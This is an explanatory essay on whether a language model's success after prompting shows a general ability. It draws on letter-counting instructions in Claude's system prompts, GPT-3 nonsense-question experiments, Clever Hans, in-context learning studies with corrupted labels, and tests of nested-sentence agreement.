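# Whether a language model that succeeds after being told how to solve a task can solve such tasks in general

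## The question, and the kinds of help a prompt can give

A language model is a program that continues text, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. A prompt is the text the model receives before it answers, including any instructions, examples or hints. Models often fail at a kind of problem but succeed once someone adds instructions for it to the prompt. Since 2020, researchers and commentators have disagreed about what such a success shows. Some take it as proof that the model had the ability all along. Others reply that the person solved the problem and the model carried out the solution. The disagreement matters to anyone who wants to predict what a model will do with a problem that nobody has written instructions for.

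Counting the letter r in "strawberry" is a small example. The right answer is three, but in late 2024 most models still answered two, according to *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024). Part of the reason is that software first cuts the text into tokens, chunks that are often several letters long, and passes the model a number for each token rather than the individual letters. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) gives the tokens for this word as "str", "raw" and "berry". The *Primer* reports that ChatGPT 4 or 4o answers three when it is asked to list the letters of the word in order and then asked how often r appears in the list.

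### Five degrees of help

A task is a kind of problem, such as counting how many times a letter appears in a word. Doing this for "strawberry" is one instance of the task. A prompt can give very different amounts of help with that instance.

| Help | What the prompt might contain | What the model still has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The answer | "There are three." | Copy it |
| A procedure | "Write a number after each letter, then count the r's." | Carry out the steps |
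| Worked examples | "banana", letter a: 3; "letter", letter t: 2 | Infer the rule and apply it |
| A hint | "Watch for a double letter near the end." | Find a way to count, and count |
| A nudge | "Think step by step." | All of it |

A procedure is a list of steps that solves every instance of the task if followed without error. Execution means carrying out a procedure that someone else supplied. A worked example is an instance and its answer, with or without the steps. A hint narrows the search for one answer without stating it. A nudge contains no information about the problem.

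The ranking is rough, because four worked examples with every step written out come close to a procedure. The kinds of help also differ in how widely they apply. A procedure for counting letters works for any word, but a prompt that tells the model to say "three" fails on "blueberry", which has two r's. The same prompt succeeds on "raspberry", which has three, so a check on a single further word can pass by luck. More help doesn't always produce better results either. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reports that Tariq Shihipar of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said examples tend to constrain its newest models.

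Anthropic has given Claude a procedure for counting letters. Its *System Prompts* archive collects the text that the company places ahead of each conversation in its chat service. In the July and September 2024 prompts for Claude Sonnet 3.5, Anthropic gave only general advice, telling Claude to think step by step on math problems, logic problems and anything else that benefits from systematic thinking. On October 22 it added a specific procedure. It wrote that Claude could count words, letters and characters accurately only by writing a "number tag" after each item, and it told Claude to do this for small counts. For long texts, Claude was to offer an approximation and explain why. The prompt for Sonnet 3.7, dated February 24, 2025, has a shorter version, in which Claude numbers each letter before answering.

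The same prompts contain an instruction about well-known puzzles, because Claude sometimes overlooked a small change to a familiar puzzle and got it wrong. In October 2024 Anthropic told the model to write out the constraints in the user's message, with quotations. By February 2025 it told the model to copy out every premise word for word, to confirm that the puzzle was not a new variant. The counting steps produce the answer if the model follows them correctly, but after copying out a puzzle's premises it still has to solve the puzzle.

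Outside readers interpreted these lines as repairs, written after someone had seen the model fail. *Claude's System Prompt* (2025) describes the counting instruction as a hot fix for a common "gotcha", and Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, compares system prompts to warning signs, which suggest that somebody once did what they warn against.

### What a success can support

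Suppose Sonnet 3.5, given the October instruction, counts the letters of a word correctly. A modest conclusion is that the model can follow the procedure in the instruction. A stronger conclusion is that it can solve this task without the procedure. An even stronger one is that it can find procedures for tasks it has not seen before.

The success directly supports only the modest conclusion that the model can carry out a method it is given. That is still useful to know, because models can make mistakes even when following a correct method. In *From Outcome to Representation* (2026), a model's written reasoning first gives the length of "strawberry" as eight letters, then as nine. It next numbers the letters correctly from 1 to 10, twice, but then returns to the idea that the word has eight.

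Testing whether a model can do the task unaided means leaving the procedure out of the prompt. The *Primer* reports that OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model (a model trained to write long intermediate steps before it answers), correctly counted three r's in "strawberry" when given only the question, in about 22 seconds. But one right answer on one famous word is weak evidence. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) presents signs that developers had by then trained recent models on the strawberry question. The leading models of November 2025 answered it correctly but still failed on slight variations. Google's Gemini, for example, failed when the word was misspelled with an extra r and the question included a distracting parenthesis. These failures were hand-picked, so they give no error rate, but they do show how a model can succeed without help in the prompt because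 training has already supplied the answer.

Anthropic's counting and puzzle instructions no longer appear in the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4 of May 22, 2025. *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions* (2025) infers that training had replaced them. If so, Sonnet 4 could count letters without a procedure in its prompt, but people had still supplied the procedure during training. Its success would also leave open whether the model could find a procedure for a task that its developers had not addressed.

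A model that succeeds at one task can fail after even a small change to it. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) asked open models to count the characters in a single word or random string. With four worked examples in the prompt, models from the Qwen3.5 family were right 70%, 88% and 96% of the time, with the largest doing best. *SyntaxBench* also asked for the text between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. Numbering the characters would in principle solve that task too, but the best of the eight models tested got only 6.75% exactly right. The English documents averaged more than 2,000 characters, so the models may have seen that counting would work but failed to carry out such a long count, though the score alone can't confirm this.

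### One prompt per task, or one prompt for all tasks

People who defend a model's abilities sometimes argue that for every task on which it fails, some prompt makes it succeed. This is easy to confuse with a much stronger statement. Write S(p, t) for "given prompt p, the model reliably solves new instances of task t". The two statements are then:

- For every task some prompt works: ∀t ∃p S(p, t)
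- One prompt works for every task: ∃p ∀t S(p, t)

Every task may have a prompt that works even if no single prompt works for every task. For example, number tags don't help with a riddle whose premise has been altered, and quoting a riddle's premises doesn't help with counting letters, so Anthropic's staff had to write a separate remedy for each. When the prompt changes with the task, someone or something has to find the right prompt. If a person does that, they may be supplying a new solution each time.

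For any single question, the weaker statement is almost trivial. The prompt can include the answer, and any program that can copy text will then answer correctly.

For a known list of tasks, a person could satisfy the stronger formula by pasting all the separate remedies into one long prompt, but this would change nothing of interest. A general prompt is therefore informative only if its author finalized it before anyone chose the problems. A held-out problem is one the author had not seen when writing the prompt, and transfer is success on problems other than those the author wrote the prompt for.

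### Elicitation or teaching

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, and there are good reasons to read the strawberry case this way. The instruction to number each letter contains neither the spelling of "strawberry" nor the count. The model produced both, and the same instruction can be used for any word. The argument is that such a short text could hardly have taught the model the skill, and more likely changed its habit of answering immediately.

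Evidence also comes from inside the models. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) made small open models give a letter count as the next token, with no room to write anything out. The models scored close to 33%, the rate expected from guessing among one, two and three. The researchers then trained simple classifiers to read the count from the models' internal activity. They concluded that the models often compute the right answer in their early and middle layers, but a few components near the end suppress it. The classifiers learned from labelled counts, so they may have worked out some of the counts themselves, and the largest models had only 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Even so, the result supports an older observation that a model's failure to produce an answer doesn't prove it lacks the knowledge.

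Teaching in the prompt means using the prompt to give a model an ability it otherwise lacks. A pupil who divides correctly by following a method on the blackboard is dividing, but nobody concludes that she could do it before the lesson. On this reading, the decisive step in the strawberry case is deciding to spell the word out and number the letters. Nothing prevented the model from doing this unasked, but it didn't, and a person who had watched it fail made the decision for it. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) fits this account well. The models it tested could recognise the letters in a word but not count them, and most failed on words in which a letter appears more than twice. The procedure provides the counting method they lacked. In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a famous illustration of execution without understanding, a man who knows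 no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rule book.

Both sides accept that the model executed the steps. They disagree about whether it could have found the steps, or the answer, without the person's help. Both readings are consistent with the model failing without the instruction and succeeding with it, so those two runs alone cannot show which is right. Finding out requires varying the help further.

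### Clever Hans

The oldest well-known test of this kind concerned a horse. In the early 1900s, a Mr. von Osten exhibited Clever Hans in Germany as a horse that could read, count and calculate, and that answered by tapping a hoof. In his book *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he separated two conditions that normally occurred together: the questioner knew the answer, and the horse could see the questioner.

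Pfungst first tested whether Hans needed the questioner to know the answer. When shown a number on a card, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 trials in which nobody present did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the experimenters repeated the sums knowing the answers, he got 29 right. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. The horse was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly could not.

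Hans was responding to two tiny movements by the questioner. After posing a problem, the questioner bent slightly forward to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Von Osten made these movements without knowing it. Pfungst confirmed the explanation by making them on purpose. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but stayed bent until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14 times.

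Much of this method carries over to prompts. The whispered sum was a held-out problem, and the equivalent is to try a prompt on questions whose answers its author does not know. The equivalent of the blinders is to remove the help or reduce it by degrees. The equivalent of the fourteen taps is to plant a false hint and see whether the model's answer follows it. Pfungst also gave little weight to a correct 3, because Hans tended to tap 3 under all sorts of conditions. Two of the model families that Datta and colleagues tested answered "1" to most letter-counting questions, so their correct 1's should also count for little.

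Other parts of the Clever Hans comparison fit prompts poorly. Pfungst needed practice to see movements that von Osten did not know he was making, whereas the cues in a prompt are written down, so anyone can check whether they include the answer, a procedure or only a nudge. But the finished prompt may not record all of the help. Someone who tries twenty wordings and publishes the one that produced a correct response, or who keeps asking "are you sure?" until the right number appears, has used knowledge of the answer much as Hans's questioners did. Detecting this requires a record of every attempt, including the failures.

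Hans got his answers from the questioner and calculated nothing, so finding the cue was enough to show that he could not do arithmetic. By contrast, a model told to number the letters of a new word produces a count that the prompt does not contain. Finding the procedure in the prompt shows where the method came from, but not what the model would have done with less help.

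## Examples in the prompt: GPT-3 and the nonsense questions

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and let a limited number of people try it that summer. The model continued whatever text it received and had not been trained as a chatbot, so anyone who wanted answers first had to write the start of a list of questions and answers. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, the software engineer Kevin Lacker (2020) used the prompt OpenAI suggested, which consisted of five ordinary questions with their answers, about topics such as life expectancy and the World Series.

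GPT-3 did well on trivia, and it answered correctly that a giraffe has two eyes. Lacker then tried questions that nobody would normally ask, and GPT-3 answered those just as readily. It answered that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Lacker concluded that the model could hold a normal conversation but was not quite able to object when a question was nonsense. He also warned that these answers all came from one prompt with no nonsense in it, and that a prompt with solved examples of similar problems could improve the results.

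Nick Cammarata of OpenAI responded with such a prompt. It described a conversation between a human and a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and gave two examples of nonsense questions. GPT-3 then replied "yo be real" to questions like Lacker's. Cammarata explained that GPT-3 continues the text as the AI in the text would, whether or not the answer is right, so the prompt has to establish what that AI can do. Lacker's five examples had shown an AI that answers every question.

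This prompt gives more help than a hint would, because it includes a warning that some questions are nonsense and the reply to give to them. But it doesn't include a method for identifying them. Either GPT-3 could already identify nonsense questions, or it learned to from two examples, or it did something simpler that happened to produce the right replies.

### Sabeti's longer test

Cammarata said that he hadn't tried many prompts and might have been lucky, so Arram Sabeti checked. With Cammarata's prompt, GPT-3 gave "yo" a 36% probability of being the first word of its reply to the question about bonks and quoits. The next most probable word, at 17.5%, was "A", which led to "A quoit has two bonks." In *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, Sabeti (2020) wrote a longer prompt with eight ordinary questions and five nonsense ones. With that prompt, he asked GPT-3 51 new questions, setting it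 to always give its most probable continuation.

GPT-3 sorted 14 of the 15 nonsense questions correctly. Its one mistake was on how to calculate the volume of a square, which people also get wrong. It accepted 29 of the 36 sensible questions, though its answers to them were often false (it said that a bulldozer could fit inside a breadbox). Most of its errors were on sensible questions that nobody could answer, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Julius Caesar. GPT-3 called five of those ten questions nonsense, partly because the prompt offered no way to say "I don't know".

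One of the 29 successes came only after Sabeti changed the prompt. GPT-3 first answered "How does a computer hard drive work?" with "yo be real", and gave that reply about twice the probability of the next best. Sabeti noticed that both of the prompt's "how" questions were nonsense. He added two sensible ones, about how to change a tire and how a radio works, and GPT-3 then answered the hard drive question properly. He counted that answer as correct, although the original prompt would have scored 28.

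One point out of 36 hardly matters in itself, but Sabeti gained it by fitting the prompt to a test question. He knew the hard drive question was sensible, saw the model get it wrong, and rewrote the prompt until the reply changed. The new prompt may well have helped with other "how" questions too, but the hard drive question was no longer held out, so it could no longer test the prompt.

### Changing an example until its answer flips

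Sabeti suspected that GPT-3 was relying too heavily on the examples he had given it. He rewrote four of his nonsense examples as sensible questions, staying as close to the original wording as he could.

| Nonsense example in the prompt | Sensible rewrite | GPT-3's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How do you sporkle a morgle? | How do you spackle a wall? | yo be real |
| How many rainbows does it take to jump from Hawaii to seventeen? | Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows? | yo be real |
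| What is the square root of banana? | What is the square root of 16? | 4 |
| Where do rocks learn to play piano? | Where do people learn to play piano? | yo be real |

The Hawaii question in the table was his third attempt, and GPT-3 had called the first two nonsense as well. He needed three wordings to get an answer to the piano question. He tried eight rewrites in all, and GPT-3 got six wrong. None of these are counted in the 29 out of 36.

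The rewrites are a much harder test than the 51 questions, even though a person would find them just as easy. If GPT-3 had simply found the example most like each new question and replied in the same way, it would still have done well on most of Sabeti's list, since questions full of invented words resemble "sporkle a morgle" and questions about state capitals resemble the ones about presidents. A correct reply therefore can't show whether GPT-3 relied on a question's meaning or on its resemblance to an example. Changing an example just enough to reverse the right answer distinguishes the two, much as Pfungst's whispered sums distinguished what Clever Hans could work out from what his questioner knew.

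However, GPT-3 was doing more than following the crude rule. It rejected "How many kidneys does a pencil have?" but answered the same question about a cow, and it rejected a question about the number of eyes on a foot but answered the same one about a chicken. The questions in each pair also differ by only a word or two, but none of them was in the prompt. With the examples in the prompt, GPT-3 replied correctly to most questions but did worst on those that closely resembled an example. Without the nonsense example, it would probably have tried to answer the question about rainbows in Hawaii, so its rejection of that question doesn't show that it could make no sense of it.

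The argument resumed in June 2022, after the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote in *The Economist* that GPT-3's absurd answers revealed a hollowness beneath its surface. The LessWrong user rictic (2022) replied in *contra hofstadter on gpt 3 nonsense* with a two-sentence "yo be real" prompt that contained no worked examples. The user flipped a coin to decide whether each question would be nonsense or real, and reported that a newer version of GPT-3, text-davinci-002, reliably distinguished Hofstadter's nonsense questions from real ones on the first and only attempt.

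The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) suspected instead that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, and would therefore reject questions that were odd but meaningful. He changed the prompt to allow three replies (the answer, "I don't know", or "yo be real"), added three examples, and reported every question he tried, about two dozen.

GPT-3 called some meaningful questions nonsense, including whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system and whether any Dutch landscape painting hangs within a mile of a hot dog stand. It said "I don't know" when asked whether someone could put a tomato on top of their driver's license, or whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. It tried to answer seven questions and got five right. Davis judged that GPT-3 separated the three categories better than chance but certainly not reliably, and he stressed that his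 sample was very small.

His list happens to include some pairs of similar questions. GPT-3 said correctly that a solar eclipse would be visible in Buffalo on April 8, 2024, but then said the same of April 7. It got another pair about right, since it didn't know the name of the prophet Amos's mother and said "yo be real" about his pet lobster. Sabeti's results also fit Davis's hypothesis only in part. GPT-3 accepted all six of Sabeti's questions about physical impossibilities, including whether a human can swallow an elephant whole, which few people ask. It rejected the Hawaii question, which is an ordinary one.

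A commenter on rictic's post objected more generally that announcing that some questions will be nonsense makes the task far easier. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so before reading a question, a model should give it, say, a 1 in 10,000 chance of being nonsense. The announcement might raise that to 1 in 3. If the model says "yo be real" once the probability reaches 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, the wording of the question has to raise the odds by a factor of 8 when the starting chance is 1 in 3 (odds of 1 to 2), and by a factor of about 40,000 when it is 1 in 10,000. The commenter's starting figures were guesses, but better guesses would hardly close that gap. A superficial cue, such as "Obama" and "prime number" in the same sentence, might raise the odds by a factor of 8 even if the model doesn't understand the question at all.

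GPT-3's success therefore depended partly on the prompt. Lacker had tested whether GPT-3 would object to nonsense without being told to, and Cammarata and rictic showed that it could often spot nonsense when told to look for it. Another commenter reported that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, handled such questions without the "yo be real" prompt. As with Claude and letter counting, further training had apparently made the instruction unnecessary.

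### Whether any prompt works

The essayist Gwern Branwen often saw people present failures of GPT-3 that he then found a better prompt could fix. "The question is not whether a given prompt works, but whether any prompt works," Branwen (2020) wrote in *GPT 3*. He argued that sampling, in which software picks each next token according to the probabilities that the model assigns, can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. A wrong answer may reflect ignorance, but it may also result from a badly written prompt, unsuitable settings or an unlucky draw.

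Branwen compared this to an IQ test, which is hard to ace by accident but easy to fail on purpose. A psychologist who gets a low score from a frightened or sullen child has therefore learned little about the child's intelligence. He likewise wanted critics of GPT-3 to try several prompts, check the sampling settings, and look at where an answer goes wrong before declaring that language models can't do something. This was fair criticism of how some people used Lacker's post. A commenter on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* complained that magazines and blogs kept linking to Lacker's post as proof of the model's stupidity.

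As a general principle, though, the argument has a serious weakness. No number of failures can disprove the claim that some prompt makes GPT-3 succeed at a task, because there is always another prompt to try. A single success is enough to prove it, and if the prompt may include the answer, the claim is trivially true.

The IQ analogy also assumes that the prompt adds no information. But showing a child five solved problems of the same kind, unlike putting her at ease, tells her something about the next question on the test. Branwen wrote that prompts "teach GPT-3 what one wants", and that a longer prompt is more like training the model. If so, a success under a long prompt can't by itself prove that the model already had the knowledge.

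Branwen's own practice was better than his slogan. He once gave GPT-3 examples of parity, the task of saying whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd or even number of ones. He looked at the probabilities GPT-3 gave the two possible answers, not just at which answers it got wrong. They stayed almost exactly at 50:50 however many examples he added, which he took to mean that GPT-3 was learning nothing from them. This doesn't rule out that a better prompt would work, but it is much stronger evidence of an inability than one silly answer.

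Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, supplied the best evidence for the part of Branwen's argument that concerns failures. They asked three open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. They drew 1,000 answers from the model for each question. They also trained a simple classifier on other questions to judge from the model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was correct. Their measure of knowledge looks at every pairing of a correct answer with a wrong one:

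K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

The score can be the probability that the model writes the answer, or it can come from the classifier. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2, a model from Google, gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. Two acceptable answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones make eight pairs. The model's probabilities ranked three pairs correctly, so K was 0.375. The classifier ranked all eight correctly, so its K was 1. Yet "Volvo Buses", the answer the classifier put first, didn't appear once in the 1,000 samples.

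Across the three models, the classifier found on average 40% more knowledge than any measure based on the model's output probabilities. For 7.2% of the questions, no correct answer appeared in 1,000 samples even though the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, so repeated failure doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

Repeated failures are still evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong, and the classifier found complete hidden knowledge in only about one in eight of these cases. Gekhman and colleagues also used a single wording for each question, so a different prompt might have produced some of the missing answers. The study tested knowledge of facts, such as who built a bus. Finding a method for an unfamiliar problem is a different ability, and the study provides no evidence about whether methods can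 be hidden in the same way.

### Scrambling the examples

A natural way to check whether a success comes from the prompt is to corrupt the prompt and see whether the model still succeeds. Researchers have done this many times in studies of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt with no change to its parameters. Most of these studies used classification tasks, in which the model assigns each text a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review.

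Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested GPT-3 and five smaller models on 26 datasets, with 16 examples in each prompt. The examples had either correct labels or labels drawn at random, so a glowing review might be labeled "negative". Correctly labeled examples usually improved performance a lot compared with no examples, and random labels reduced that improvement by only 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all the models. Even when every label was wrong, the models usually did better than with no examples.

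Other kinds of damage cost much more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the setups, and dropping the pairing of text and label removed most or all of the benefit. So the examples were useful mainly because they showed what the texts looked like, which labels were available and how to lay out the answer. Min and colleagues connected this with an earlier idea called task location: the model acquired the ability in training, and the examples only indicate which ability to use. (Faulty chains of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, also do surprisingly little harm in examples.)

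There were exceptions to the average, such as a dataset of financial news on which random labels lowered one model's score by nearly 14 points. The tasks were also familiar and had labels in plain English, while "Yo be real" is an odd label for an odd task. In Sabeti's test, GPT-3's replies seemed to depend closely on which questions had that label. Adding two more "how" questions with ordinary answers was enough to reverse a confident reply.

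Instructions, like examples, can mislead. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 templates for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some gave proper instructions. Irrelevant templates put an unrelated remark between the two sentences, such as one about what happens to stock when bonito flakes boil for too long. Misleading templates asked a different question, such as whether the passage was sports news. Given a few examples to learn from, models including GPT-3 did as well with irrelevant templates as with proper instructions, and often nearly as well with misleading ones. Each model did worse with at least one kind of misleading template, so the wording had some effect.

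Two years later, Webson and Pavlick, with two colleagues, gave the same kinds of prompts to people. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) reports that people also ignore irrelevant remarks and judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, apparently because that seems the obvious task. A model's good performance despite an irrelevant instruction is therefore not evidence of a defect, such as failing to read the instructions.

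People and most models did respond differently to misleading instructions. The researchers used sentence pairs for which the task in the instruction and the task of judging whether the second sentence follows from the first have opposite answers. For example, one passage says that a male rabbit is a buck and a female a doe, and the next sentence says that a female rabbit is a buck. If the instruction asks whether the two share many similar words, the answer is yes, even though the second doesn't follow from the first. People mostly did what the instruction asked, while three of the four models tended to keep judging whether the sentence followed. GPT-4 behaved more like the people, though its results varied a lot from one instruction to another.

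### Flipping the labels

Tests with random labels have a similar limitation. A model that ignores the labels and relies on what it already knows will score well, but so might a model that could have learned from them if they had contained anything to learn. To tell the two apart, a test needs consistent labels that the model couldn't produce from what it already knows.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguished between task recognition (identifying which familiar task the examples belong to) and task learning (picking up a new pairing of texts and labels). They measured recognition with random labels. To measure learning, they removed all description of the task and replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols, which they reassigned for each prompt. Even models with 350 million parameters showed some recognition from eight examples,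 and larger models did hardly better. But learning from abstract labels improved with both the size of the model and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 did as well with arbitrary numbers as with the real labels.

Even this learning was modest, because a model that learns to write 0 for an angry review and 1 for a happy one still relies on an ability it already had to tell anger from happiness. Pan and colleagues acknowledged that their "task learning" might be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model matches the new symbols to concepts it already has.

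In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) contradicted what the models knew by swapping the two labels throughout the prompt, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and negative reviews "positive". They scored the answers against the true labels. A model that normally scores 90% would still score 90% if it ignored the examples, and 10% if it followed them perfectly. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, the model that rictic used, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it was mostly following the prompt. The accuracy of the original GPT-3 models fell at most to the level of guessing. The flipped labels disrupted their answers, but the models couldn't adopt the new rule.

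This gives a more informative way to corrupt a prompt than scrambling it. The tester replaces the help with something of the same form that leads to a different, predictable answer. If the model still gives the original right answer, the specific content of the help probably wasn't what made it succeed. If it gives the altered answer, it is following the prompt. If it becomes erratic, the help mattered but the model can't use an unfamiliar version of it. The same could be done with Anthropic's letter-counting instruction, by telling the model to start numbering at 2 and report the last number it writes. A model that follows the steps would then report 11 for "strawberry". But following the prompt wouldn't show that the model lacked the ability before, since text-davinci-002 could classify reviews correctly when it wasn't given the wrong labels.

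Training strongly affects how a model uses the examples in its prompt. Wei and colleagues compared PaLM, a Google model, with Flan-PaLM, a version further trained to follow written instructions. When all the labels in the examples were flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, but no version of Flan-PaLM scored below chance. The extra training made the model better at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", but worse at using "positive" to mean negative.

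Many models still had difficulty with flipped labels in 2025. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, and they adopted the flipped meanings 0% of the time. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports severe trouble on a navigation task in which the model had to answer "No" if a series of steps led back to the start and "Yes" if it didn't. Changing the model's parameters through training worked much better than putting examples in the prompt. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model it tested, some with little more than a billion parameters, could learn flipped labels on one group of tasks. Different standards of success may explain much of the conflict. The last study counted an improvement over a baseline as learning,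 while Krishna Kumar required correct answers under the flipped meanings.

These results are a poor guide to the leading models of 2026. The models that Krishna Kumar tested were far smaller than the largest PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters. In 2023, the ability to follow flipped labels appeared mainly in the largest models, which suggests that today's leading models should have it. The Flan-PaLM result suggests the opposite, because chat models also have extensive training in following instructions. It isn't obvious which effect would be stronger when the examples contradict the ordinary meaning of a word.

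## Equal instructions for people and models: the nested-sentence tests

Psychologists usually tell participants what the task is, show them an example and often let them practise, and the participants still get credit for solving the problems. Defenders of language models argue that a model should also get credit when its prompt does the same job as those instructions. A dispute about grammar gave researchers a chance to check this, because the original comparison was between trained people and models that had received no prompt.

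### Verbs that agree with distant nouns

In English, a present-tense verb agrees with its subject, which isn't always the nearest noun. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", one clause sits inside another. "Are" agrees with "keys", although seven words separate them, and "holds" agrees with "man" rather than "cabinet". A reader has to remember both subjects and match each to its verb. Many linguists regard recursion, the ability to nest one structure inside another of the same kind, as a hallmark of human language.

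Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021). They gave each model the beginning of a sentence and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the correct verb form ("holds") or the wrong one ("hold"), so guessing would produce 50% errors. With a short inner clause, as in "The keys that the man holds are red", the largest model made almost no errors on either verb.

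Adding three words such as "near the cabinets" raised the error rate on the inner verb above 50% in one arrangement, where a singular inner subject stands between two plural nouns ("The keys that the man near the cabinets holds"). The models did better than chance on the outer verb, even though it is farther from its subject, so distance alone can't explain the errors. In an earlier study, Lakretz and other colleagues had found that people reading Italian also make more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, but still beat chance. GPT-2 was tested in English.

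The paper's title is broader than its result, since the models fell below chance on only one verb in one arrangement. But making models larger didn't seem to help. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports that GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger than the largest GPT-2, also failed to beat chance on such sentences.

### What the people had been told

The Italian participants had received instructions, examples and feedback on their answers, while the models had received only the first words of a sentence. Andrew Lampinen pointed out this difference in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* and repeated the test with a short prompt.

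*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reports that Lampinen tested two versions of the language model Chinchilla, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, and put either two or eight example sentences before each test sentence. With two examples, the smaller model did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The larger model did better than people on almost every structure. Both models improved significantly with eight examples. Lampinen noted that the two-example prompt contained less information than the instructions given to people.

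He also reanalysed the human results. Even after training, people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure. Their average was above chance partly because they improved during the experiment. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the mistake of scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do.

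The examples in the prompt probably made much of the difference. GPT-3 is larger than either version of Chinchilla and had failed without examples, and both Chinchilla models improved when the number of examples rose from two to eight. However, Chinchilla is also newer and much larger than GPT-2, so the prompt may not explain all of the improvement.

### When a prompt matches an experimenter's instructions

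Instructions tell a participant what the experimenter wants, but GPT-2 had no such information. It predicts text, and people's text contains mistakes. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) gives the example "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", which is wrong but likely because "cabinet" is so close to the verb. A model could have learned the agreement rule and still predict this mistake. A few correct sentences at the start of the prompt indicate that the rest should be correct too, as Cammarata's examples did for GPT-3.

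Examples can also reveal more than this. If the inner verb is singular and the outer verb plural in every example, a model could do well on the arrangement that GPT-2 failed on by repeating that pattern, without using the nouns. This shortcut fails when the test sentences have other combinations of singular and plural, so a good test varies them, as Lakretz and colleagues did. A prompt with instructions to list the subjects in order and then assign them to the verbs in reverse would reveal even more, because it would supply a procedure.

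Examples with the same nesting as the test sentences may also give the model practice in an unusual structure, which is harder to rule out. This doesn't undermine Lampinen's comparison with people, who had both practice and feedback, but it casts doubt on the claim that the model could have handled the sentences unaided. The same doubt applies to the people, who may have learned to handle difficult sentences during the experiment. Giving the model and the people similar help makes it fair to compare their performance, but it can't show whether the help elicited an ability or taught one.

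Researchers can also make conditions equal by withholding help from everyone, as in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles that human testers meet without instructions.

### Competence and performance

Lampinen's argument relies on the distinction between competence and performance, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, defines competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does when it has to use that knowledge. An English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". People also lose track of long nested sentences because their working memory is limited, even if they know every rule involved. By contrast, someone who has never learned Mandarin fails to understand it because they lack the knowledge.

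Psychologists try to tell whether a failure reflects a missing ability or an obstacle to showing it by removing the obstacle and testing again. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. They stare longer at objects that float without support than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect the floating objects to fall. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never its syntax.

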